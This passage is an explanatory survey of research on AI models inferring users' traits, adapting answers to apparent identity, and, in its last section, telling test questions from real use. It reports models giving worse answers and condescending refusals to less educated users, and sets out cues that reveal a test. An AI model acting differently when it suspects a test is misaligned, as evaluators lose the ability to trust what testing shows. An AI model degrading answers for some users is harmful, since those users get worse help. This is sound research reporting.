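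The 85% figure measures accuracy against labels that Staab and colleagues inferred by reading the Reddit profiles, without asking the users who they were. They used the forum names, which the models didn't receive, and search engines for the harder cases. They kept only the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight traits and 520 people. The test therefore leaves out any writer who revealed nothing to a careful human reader, so such writers can't lower the model's score.

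So GPT-4 could usually work out a trait when people could, but this doesn't mean it could work out 85% of a typical Reddit user's traits. This selection probably helps explain why its 98% for sex is so much higher than the 76% from the donated ChatGPT histories, where a weaker model had to guess every donor's gender. The top-three figure uses an even more lenient standard, since three guesses will always include the right answer when a trait has only two possible values.

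Staab and colleagues also tested whether anonymising software would have protected the writers. They used a commercial tool from Microsoft to replace names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. This table groups the labels by how hard people found them, for the traits that the tool was supposed to hide:

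| Difficulty for people | GPT-4, original text | GPT-4, anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool helped most when the writer had more or less stated the trait. "Hook turn" isn't a place name, and neither is local slang, so software that looks for place names leaves both in. (The last row is weak evidence of anything, because its percentages correspond to nine and eight correct guesses out of 13.)

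### Newer models

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private to protect the writers, so outsiders can't rerun the test on each new model. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used other collections and a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o. One collection contained the comments of 208 real Reddit users who displayed their age and sex beside their usernames. When GPT-4o simply read a user's whole history and guessed these two traits, it was right 92% of the time. The scoring was fairly lenient, since a guessed age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

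Khan and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which comments reveal a user's traits. Their own method was less accurate, at 85%, but it cites the comments behind each guess. These were typically about 3% of a user's history, or 13 to 14 comments for the average user, who had written 450. From the cited comments alone, GPT-4o got 52% of the traits right, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments. Guessing sex at random and never guessing age would score about 25%, so the model must often have declined to guess when given random comments. Still, only a few of a user's comments seem to reveal much about them.

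Kaneko and colleagues gave newer models a harder test, in which every trait of every user counted. They simulated 300 users and scored the models' guesses about 24 traits, including which of 234 areas the user lived in and which of 152 occupations they had. Given records of 80 conversations per user, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66% right and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got 65%. The models that had held the conversations averaged 59%.

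These averages hide large differences between common and uncommon traits. In runs where the simulated users avoided stating their traits, an assistant sometimes brought up health insurance. When the user didn't refuse to discuss it, the model's next guess was right for 90% of users with insurance and 27% of those without.

### From comments to questions

Reddit commenters are often telling others about their lives, while people who ask a question mainly want an answer. Staab and colleagues increased this difference by taking comments only from forums where they expected personal details. The commuter who complains about hook turns might only ever ask a chatbot to recommend a podcast for the drive. According to *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, the main earlier collections all consist of social-media text.

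Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Dialog*, came closer to questions by inventing users who talk to an assistant. They built each test case in four steps:

1. A program gives the user a set of traits, such as an age, an income level and a profession.
2. GPT-4o writes a short exchange that hints at one of these traits, checks that the hint is recognisable, and rewrites the exchange if it isn't.
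3. GPT-4o does the same for each of the other relevant traits, which makes about four exchanges on average.
4. The model under test reads the conversation, works out the traits, and uses them to answer a new request, such as whether the user should take up yoga.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred the traits better than human readers did. But the comparison used only two human readers, with just one reader for each of the 100 conversations.

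This benchmark can't be used to measure how much more accurate a model becomes with each extra question, because each exchange hints at a different trait. A longer conversation gives the model more traits to guess without adding evidence about any one of them.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) measured how quickly users introduce new words in real conversations. In 187 commercial conversations with at least five user messages, the first message typically contained 24.5% of the distinct content words the user would type. This rose to 42.9% after two messages, 57.1% after three, 73.7% after four and 86.8% after five. Later messages therefore keep adding new words, though many of them may reveal nothing new about the person. Some evidence suggests that models benefit from reading a user's text in order. In *StreamProfileBench* (2026), they did better when they refined a user's profile step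 by step, and this wasn't because the full text was too long for them.

Which traits a model can infer depends on what people talk about. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 80% of GPT-5.2's inferences about users' interests received high scores, compared with 67% of those about where they lived and 45% of those about who was in their family.

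Kaneko and colleagues also ran a small pilot with real people. Eight participants each brought requests from their own lives to an assistant over 30 conversations. They had seen a list of eight traits and been told not to state any of them. By the end, the model was right about 34 of the 64 traits. Participants remembered stating 25 of those 34. Much of what a model learns from people's requests may therefore be things they tell it outright, even when they are trying not to.

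### Invented users and familiar tests

Using invented users avoids privacy risks, but it makes the test somewhat circular. Peng and colleagues kept only the hints that GPT-4o could recognise, so their test favours clues that are obvious to language models. A real 60-year-old might give no sign of their age, or a sign that no model would write. Human reviewers agreed that 92% of the hints fitted the intended trait, but they may share the model's stereotypes. People also couldn't reliably tell the invented conversations from real ones (they were right 52% of the time), which is good evidence that the text sounds natural, but not that real people with these traits write such things.

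The same worry applies to SynthPAI, a widely used collection of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented Reddit users. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 89% on it when it read each user's comments directly.

A model's training data may also include the test itself, which researchers call *benchmark leakage*. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so companies may have trained newer models on its comments together with the answers. Tests that use real Reddit comments have a milder version of this problem, since a model may have trained on the same person's other posts. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models they tested had memorised the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations, but their check doesn't cover models released since.

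### Whether people see it coming

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can foresee these inferences. They showed 240 people in the United States four SynthPAI comments each. From each comment, a language model could infer one of eight traits. Participants didn't know that there was only one, and rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. They rated the right trait "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from picking points on the five-point scale at random.

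That comparison isn't very informative, because a participant who called everything "likely" would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore used a second score, which gives half the marks for spotting the right trait and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, slightly better than the 0.5 they would have got by calling all eight traits "likely" or all eight "unlikely". They were best at spotting when a comment revealed location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%).

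Most people might not expect a model to infer that someone is a taxi driver from a remark that turning 30 made "folks" respect "me driving them around more". But the participants were judging invented comments by strangers. They may be better at judging which of their own messages are revealing, or they may be too used to the details of their own lives to notice them.

### Curiosity and discomfort

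Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people what a model could infer about them from their ChatGPT history and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. The users had picked about half of these, and the tool had picked the rest because they seemed especially sensitive.

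Surprisingly, participants were more curious than worried. On five-point scales, they gave an average of 4.3 for feeling interested and 1.7 for feeling upset, and their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. (As with the donated histories, people who worry about such inferences were probably less likely to take part.)

Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising bothered people most. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 4.8 for the 82 that were least intrusive and least surprising. When the tool suggested that one participant might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not expected the tool to infer this from her earlier conversations.

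Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. This is hard to compare with the Reddit scores because many of the inferences were about personality or habits, and people readily accept vague descriptions of their own character. Of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

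Comfort also depended on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.8 for the AI company itself, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf.

### Rewriting a message to hide a trait

Wang and colleagues told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer the trait. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details from prompts, succeeded with at most 24%, counting only the comments where it found something to remove.

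To hide a writer's trait, a rewrite has to change the words that reveal it. In the comment "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!", replacing "MBA" with "Getting my degree" hid the writer's level of education, but deleting only "career-wise" did not.

To compare strategies, the researchers examined 124 rewrites, some of which combined several strategies. They had deliberately chosen similar numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates in this sample are too high. The last column is a rough correction, which assumes that exactly half of the sample had worked:

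| Strategy | Rewrites using it | Success rate in sample | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 36% | about 18% |
| Deleting details | 41 | 63% | about 40% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% | about 43% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 14 | 71% | about 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% | about 35% |

Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and clearly the least effective. The other four are too close to rank with samples this small.

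A reader who can ask follow-up questions makes hiding harder. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, had seven language models draft messages for users with something to hide, in 792 invented scenarios. Suppose a user needs a day off for a job interview. The model can leave out the reason, generalise it ("a personal commitment") or replace it with a false one ("a dental appointment"). Another model then played the boss and asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and a third tried to guess the secret. A correct guess counted as 1 and the right general category as 0.5. These are the averages for the seven models, with usefulness on a scale up to 1:

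| Strategy | Leakage after follow-up | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Generalise | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Replace | 0.22 | 0.94 |

Follow-up questions increased the share of exact guesses by 12 percentage points when the model had made the detail more general, 8 when it had left the detail out and 4 when it had replaced it with a false one. A plausible excuse usually stops the questions that a vague answer would prompt. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacement because it has the best combined score for privacy and usefulness. But replacement means that the assistant lies to the user's boss, and leaving the detail out still keeps it more secret.

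False details are riskier in a question than in an excuse, because a parent who changes a child's age to hide something about the family may get an answer with a dose that is dangerous for the child.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) presents a stronger defence. It cut the accuracy of inferences from real users' text to below 5% on open models, which anyone can download. Only part of the method works on closed models such as GPT-4o, where the protection was weaker.

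### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now keep notes on earlier conversations, and these can lead people to reveal more. Kaneko and colleagues describe a loop:

1. A user mentions in passing that their shifts keep changing.
2. The assistant stores this in its notes.
3. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that assumes the user works shifts.
4. The user goes along with this and adds a detail, which the assistant stores too.

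To measure the effect, they had Claude Sonnet 5 play the 300 simulated users, each of whom brought 80 requests to an assistant. The assistant could consult its notes in one condition but not in the other. A model then guessed the user's traits from the complete notes in both conditions, so any difference had to come from what happened in the conversations. On average, it got 59.3% of the traits right when the assistant had used its notes and 53.3% when it hadn't.

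The difference appeared only after the assistant had replied. About 21% of users' opening messages stated a trait outright in both conditions, but among later messages the figure was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. This loop would not arise with an asker who never reacts to answers, as in the simplest version of the problem.

Kaneko and colleagues then tried to break the loop by editing ten conversations to remove everything in the assistant's replies that stated or assumed certain traits. There were 37 new disclosures per 1,000 traits instead of 58, a drop of 21. The drop would have been about 9 if each edit had affected only the user's next message. It was larger because preventing one disclosure also prevented later ones that it would have prompted.

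The eight people in the pilot showed the same pattern. The model made its first correct guess about a trait 31 times in the half of the conversations where their assistant had access to its notes, and 7 times in the other half.

Reducing the leakage usually made the assistant less useful. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the replies out of five for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they followed on from earlier conversations. These results are averages for two of the assistants:

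| Setting | Traits inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with the user's messages anonymised | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, with the notes anonymised | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, with an instruction not to mention or assume traits | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction was the best compromise. It reduced leakage to the level without memory and kept most of the benefits, although the model could still infer more than half of the traits. But only the company that runs the assistant can ensure that it always has such an instruction. People who don't trust the company can anonymise their messages, which reveals less but loses nearly all of the improvement in coherence.

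## How models change their answers according to who seems to be asking

In most of the experiments in the last section, researchers told a model to guess things about a writer. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter gives no such instruction. A model that could work out this person's age may never do so, or may do so without changing its reply. Researchers have to compare the replies themselves to find out whether they depend on who seems to be asking.

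### Changing only the clue

The standard experiment keeps a request fixed and changes one clue about who is asking. If the replies differ, the clue caused the difference. Social scientists used this method long before chatbots. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

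A chatbot can give different replies to the same words, so researchers have to run each version of a prompt many times. Even then, a small change in wording can make an effect disappear. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of teaching and engineering projects shifted when the researchers changed the user's name. When they also replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

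In some experiments, the prompt states who is asking. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) puts a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each task, and runs every task with all eight combinations of two ages, two genders and two origins. Other experiments use a name, a dialect or a hobby to test whether the model adapts to a trait the user never stated. Researchers call such adaptation *implicit personalisation*.

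Subtle clues are harder to change without changing something else. Rewriting a request in another dialect also changes its grammar and vocabulary, which might affect the reply regardless of who seems to be asking. Clues also vary in strength. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different clues to the same group change models' behaviour in different ways, and attributes this to both problems. Models sometimes missed even a plain statement. When users said they were Black, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 identified them as Black more than 99% of the time, but a smaller model, OLMo 2, did so only 65% of the time.

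When a request contained no clue to the user's race, Llama and OLMo classified nearly every user as white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". So a request without clues isn't a neutral baseline for every model. Results obtained using names as clues also may not hold for dialects.

### Names in real chats

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. Eloundou and colleagues used this feature to study six of OpenAI's models, replaying the first message of real chats as if someone with a different name had sent it. They couldn't replay whole chats, because a user's second message may depend on the first reply. Another language model then compared the replies across millions of chats.

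"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no statistically significant difference in the accuracy or other measures of quality of replies to users with male and female names, or with names associated with different races. The researchers also counted harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Since such differences can occur by chance, they subtracted the cases where the advice was reversed. The resulting rate for gender was below 0.1% of pairs of replies to random English requests. It was highest when users asked for a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, averaged above 2% on that task, while no other model averaged above 1% on any task.

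*Reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards the kinds of replies a company wants, reduced stereotypes in these models' answers. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before that stage.

These results are fairly reassuring about names, at least for OpenAI's 2024 models. But a name is only one clue, and the experiment excludes the others by design, such as differences in what real men and women ask and how they write. The results are less certain for race than for gender, because the grading model agreed less well with human raters about which replies were racial stereotypes.

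### Wrong answers for less educated users

A second study from 2024, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, is much less reassuring. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The right answer is the same for everybody, so a drop in accuracy can't be helpful tailoring.

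On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse when the biography described a user with little education or a non-native speaker of English than with no biography. The drops on the science questions were smaller, and GPT-4's slight drop for less educated users wasn't significant. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the worst answers overall.

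Claude also refused to answer these users far more often, but the other two models didn't:

| Model | Refusals, no biography | Refusals, less educated foreign user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users and judged about 44% of them condescending or mocking. In one, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same kinds of question correctly for other people.

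Training may explain why models change their answers according to who seems to be asking. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that match their misconceptions. A model could then learn to give such answers to people who seem to know little. Training may also make models less likely to answer when they might be wrong and the person asking couldn't spot the mistake.

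The biographies were very strong clues, and a language model had written most of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such texts tend to be caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. People also rarely write a paragraph about their background before asking a science question. The use of these biographies probably explains much of the contrast with OpenAI's study, which used real requests and changed only a first name.

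*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found a similar problem in Llama 3.3 70B, another model from 2024. When the model was given the same question under different user identities, its accuracy depended on who seemed to be asking. Its internal knowledge of the facts stayed much the same, but the identity affected which answer it gave.

### Miso soup and clothing design

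Most people reveal themselves through smaller details than a biography, such as their tastes and hobbies. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested the effect of these details with 14,000 artificial conversations. In each one, a simulated user greets the model and then asks for six pieces of advice, such as what else to eat if they like miso soup. Some conversations mention neutral items, such as bread and water, while others mention items that fit a stereotype about one group. The user either begins by stating a trait, which the later items may contradict, or states none.

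The researchers tested three small open models in several ways, first by asking direct questions such as "What is my race?" After conversations full of stereotyped items, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. A user who tried this would conclude that the chatbot had assumed nothing about them.

They also used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. By this measure, the models looked far less neutral. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified users as Asian after 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

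The researchers took these readings after adding the words "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation. This practically prompts the model to guess, so the readings don't quite show what it infers unprompted. In neutral conversations, the probe's age readings for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards "child", though details such as a taste for bread don't suggest that the user is a child.

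Stronger evidence comes from indirect questions, where the model's guess about the user shows up in its answer. When a user with stereotypically Asian tastes asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. This request is hard to fulfil without guessing, although the model could have asked which culture the user meant.

Stating a trait made models less likely to rely on a stereotype, but didn't always prevent it. When a man said he was a man and then talked about clothing design, a model could still treat him as a woman. In conversations where the user's stated gender conflicted with the stereotype, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an extra 8% to 26% of its answers to indirect questions.

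### A dashboard for the user

If a probe can read a model's picture of the user, software can also show that picture to the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot called TalkTuner that does this:

1. Probes read the model's internal activity for traits such as the user's age, gender and socio-economic status.
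2. A panel beside the chat displays the current estimates and updates them as the conversation goes on.
3. The user can change an estimate. The software then adjusts the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with the new value, and the model answers again.

In one study, nineteen people used a chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They tried an ordinary chat window, a version that displayed the model's estimates about the user, and a version that also let them change those estimates. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, the same work found evidence that users the model classified as men got longer and more detailed replies than those it classified as women.

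Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations in which a language model played different kinds of user, often conveying a trait through stereotypes. A probe trained this way may partly detect the stereotype instead of the trait. In their 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training probes only on introductions that stated a trait or left it out.

They then used their probes to correct the models, and it seems easier to replace a model's assumption about the user than to erase it. When they pushed a model's internal activity towards the trait that the user had stated, it rated that trait as the most probable in more than 77% of the conflicting conversations. Pushing too hard made the model repeat only the name of the group. For users who had stated nothing, pushing towards "no information" tended to make the models mention the stereotyped group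 even more often.

A trait on the dashboard may also have no effect on the reply. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, predicted the opinions of people with various identities. The researchers could read these identities from the model's internal activity, but replacing a person's entire identity moved the predictions by only 3.9% of their total error. The predictions differed slightly from person to person but were equally wrong. A user who corrects the gender on a dashboard may therefore be changing something the model wouldn't have used.

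### Details that leak into the answer

Irrelevant information about users can also affect replies. When Terra Blevins and colleagues gave older models the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They call this *semantic leakage*. According to Beeker, in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, the team compared more than 100 such prompts with versions that lacked the irrelevant detail. GPT-4o leaked more than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and models given extra training to follow instructions leaked more than those without it.

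Guessing that someone who likes yellow is a bus driver is defensible, because the prompt requires a job as the answer and gives only one fact, and liking yellow probably does make that job slightly more likely. It becomes a problem when a model changes its advice because of such a weak clue.

Assistants that keep notes on their users have many more details to draw on. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their histories. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no explicit request to remember anything in the user's message, though they searched for words like "remember" and "store" and may have missed some requests. About 38% of the notes recorded something the user wanted.

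Of the notes, 84% were directly grounded in what users had written. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested how well recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, use such details, compared with human judgement. The models marked 20% to 40% more user details as relevant to a request than people did. People judged the models' tailored replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases.

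Some of the details were dubious in the first place. When Llama 3.3 profiled users from real conversations, it inferred from a single translation request that one was learning French. It credited another with five years of marketing experience, which came from a cover letter for a fictional applicant.

### A thousand people send the same message

A guess about the asker's aims can matter more than a guess about their age, because a few askers want to hurt somebody. The model usually can't tell which ones, so Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. For example, Claude might imagine 1,000 users asking about dangerous household chemicals.

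Claude receives one conversation at a time, but it will respond in much the same way to everybody who sends the same words in the same context. In effect it is setting a policy for all of them. One way to compare policies is to add up the consequences for each kind of sender u:

value of answering = Σ (number of senders of type u) × (benefit or harm of answering u)

These numbers are only illustrative, with a refusal counting as zero:

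| Message | Harmless senders | Benefit to each | Harmful senders | Harm from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 995 | 1 | 5 | 10 | +945 |
| Give me detailed steps for making a toxic gas at home | 900 | 1 | 100 | 100 | −9,100 |
| How could I make a deadly virus spread more easily? | 999 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | −999,001 |

In every row, at least 90% of the senders are harmless, so a model that guessed the most likely kind of sender and acted on that would answer all three messages. Under the policy view, a model should refuse the last one, even though 999 out of 1,000 people had a good reason to send it. Anthropic accepts this for the most dangerous requests, where even one harmful sender in a million may be too many. It also accepts that Claude can sometimes help when most senders mean harm, if the answer could do little damage or would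 greatly benefit the others.

A refusal on these grounds needn't accuse anyone. Since the person asking is probably harmless, Claude can decline without treating them as a suspect.

The method is hard to apply in practice because a model's policy affects who sends which messages. Suppose a model explains the virus only to people who say they are vaccine researchers. This might work at first, because few people would bother to lie. Once word gets around, people with bad intentions will make the same claim, and it will stop being good evidence that someone is a researcher. A series of questions can also reveal an aim that no single question shows, so the model may have to consider everyone who would plausibly have the whole conversation.

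The same approach works for harmless uncertainty. In the example about a child's dose, the asker who used clinical shorthand was probably a nurse but might have been a parent. A reply that gives the dose by weight and adds a line on when to call a doctor would serve both, and would take the nurse a few extra seconds to read.

### ChatGPT's guess about age

Outside the model's replies, companies also act on traits they infer about users. The most prominent example is OpenAI's system for estimating whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, which it began rolling out in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a later OpenAI help page, adds the general topics that people talk about, so the system uses what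 people ask as well as information their questions alone wouldn't give.

If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August 2026, these accounts have moved into ChatGPT for Teens. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to this more protective version. The estimate can also override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

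OpenAI has not published an error rate on these pages, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported an internal one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who used ChatGPT each week.

The effect of the opposite error, flagging adults as minors, depends heavily on how many users are adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and the system wrongly flags 5% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration. Teen mode would then contain 45 million adults and the 88 million minors flagged correctly, so about a third of the people in it would be adults.

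Adults in this position can appeal by sending a live selfie or a photo of an official document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI receives the user's date of birth or an age estimate, but not the picture, and stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that many of these users are bothered that a system has misread them and that they have to hand over more personal details to correct it.

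Appeals also fix only one kind of mistake, because an adult in teen mode has a reason to complain but a 15-year-old with an adult account usually doesn't. This makes the October 2026 tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* more worrying. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 will be moved to teen mode automatically. The tests don't measure the error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts would contain months of homework and other clues, but they do show that the system can fail to switch an account even when the user states their age.

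### Whether to adapt at all

Few people would want a chatbot to ignore strong signs that it is talking to a child. Eloundou and colleagues describe the more general argument that a reply suited to the user's probable traits may be more useful on average. They also give the main argument against adapting to a user's name, which is that names don't reliably reveal gender or race.

Adapting answers to who seems to be asking can leave the same people worse off every time, even if it improves answers on average. Bayes' rule seems to support adapting, since even an unreliable clue is better than none if the model gives it the right weight. But if a model adapted its replies to Llama 3.3's guesses about gender, the women whom Llama classified as men in the donated ChatGPT histories would get replies meant for men. They would have no way to notice, because they never see the reply that another user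 would have got.

One proposed compromise is to adapt the style of an answer but not its content. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation* does this by removing inessential clues about identity from the question, generating an answer, and then, if desired, adjusting the style to suit the user. This would have protected the less educated users in the 2024 experiment, who needed the same facts as everyone else, at most explained more simply. The method only works if the system can tell which clues are inessential. A user's age, for example, is irrelevant to a question about chemistry homework but essential to one about a drug dose. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models are not very good at making this distinction.

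The policy approach to aims raises a similar problem. Under Bayes' rule, anything more common among harmful senders counts against the person asking, whether it is a request for step-by-step instructions or a dialect. But people choose what to request, while most people's dialect depends on where they grew up. A model that became more cautious because of a dialect would penalise everyone who speaks it for the actions of a few. A company could reasonably let the content of a request affect how cautious the model is and have it ignore clues to identity, even if this made the model's guesses slightly less accurate.

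A model often doesn't need to guess who is asking. If someone asks how much paracetamol a child can have, the model can ask for the child's weight, which matters far more to the dose than whether the person typing is a parent or a nurse.

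## Whether models can tell a test question from a real one

Before releasing a model, a company tests it with thousands of questions, partly to find out whether it will help people do harm. These tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way with real users. Like Orne's participants, a model might behave differently once it recognises a test, so researchers try to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

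### What gives a test away

The format alone is often enough to identify a test question. MMLU, one of the best-known exams for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. Most real requests don't come with a list of options, though people do sometimes paste multiple-choice homework into a chatbot.

Tests of good behaviour can also be recognisable because testers usually invent the people, companies and websites in a harmful request, and invented names can look fake. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) uses this in 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In one pair, the user wants a post claiming, without evidence, that vaccines contain harmful substances, and plans to share it on a health forum. The forum's web address looks ordinary in one version and contains "mockplatform" in the other.

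Scripted scenarios also tend to be tidy. A real inbox is full of irrelevant messages, while a scripted one may contain little besides the evidence of fraud that the testers want the model to find.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 questions that can help a model decide whether a conversation is a test. One is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like, which is close to Gaszczyk's first condition for an exam question. Another is whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone.

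None of these signs is conclusive. Anthropic describes training tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested because something was broken. In one, the database it was supposed to use was empty, and in another it had to prove a false theorem. But real databases are sometimes empty, and real people sometimes test chatbots for fun.

### Asking the model afterwards

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it was a test. Laine and colleagues did this on a small scale in the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which covers seven aspects of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In one part, the model reads short texts and decides whether each comes from testing or from deployment, meaning ordinary use by real users. All 16 models they tested beat chance on the dataset as a whole, but even the best, Claude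 3 Opus, did far worse than people on some tasks.

Some of this ability depends on exact wording. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 400 of the dataset's questions to 36 open models, first as written and then in a neutral paraphrase. The paraphrase made 13 of the models significantly less accurate, and the average drop was about 5 percentage points.

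In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, including both tests and real use. They scored nine models by AUC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on *agentic* transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

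Li and colleagues updated this work with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript and counted how many of its answers were "test". The AUCs of the 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

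An AUC of 0.89 is well above chance, but it wouldn't let a model classify a particular prompt with certainty. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.88. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, then out of 100,000 conversations the model flags 80 of the 100 tests and 19,980 real conversations, so only about 0.4% of its flags are correct. If the model instead expected half of all conversations to be tests, it should assign an 80% probability to a flagged conversation being a test. As with the nurse and the parent, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody knows what prior a model uses.

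Asking whether a transcript is a test may also make a model more likely to judge that it is. Li and colleagues chose AUC partly because it depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts, so it stays the same if the question raises every transcript's score by the same small amount. AUC doesn't protect against this effect if the question mostly raises the scores of real conversations that were already a bit odd.

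The choice of question can reverse the result. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, one in programming and one in a range of professional jobs. It answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the same conversation came from. Both answers are defensible, since somebody had turned realistic work into a benchmark.

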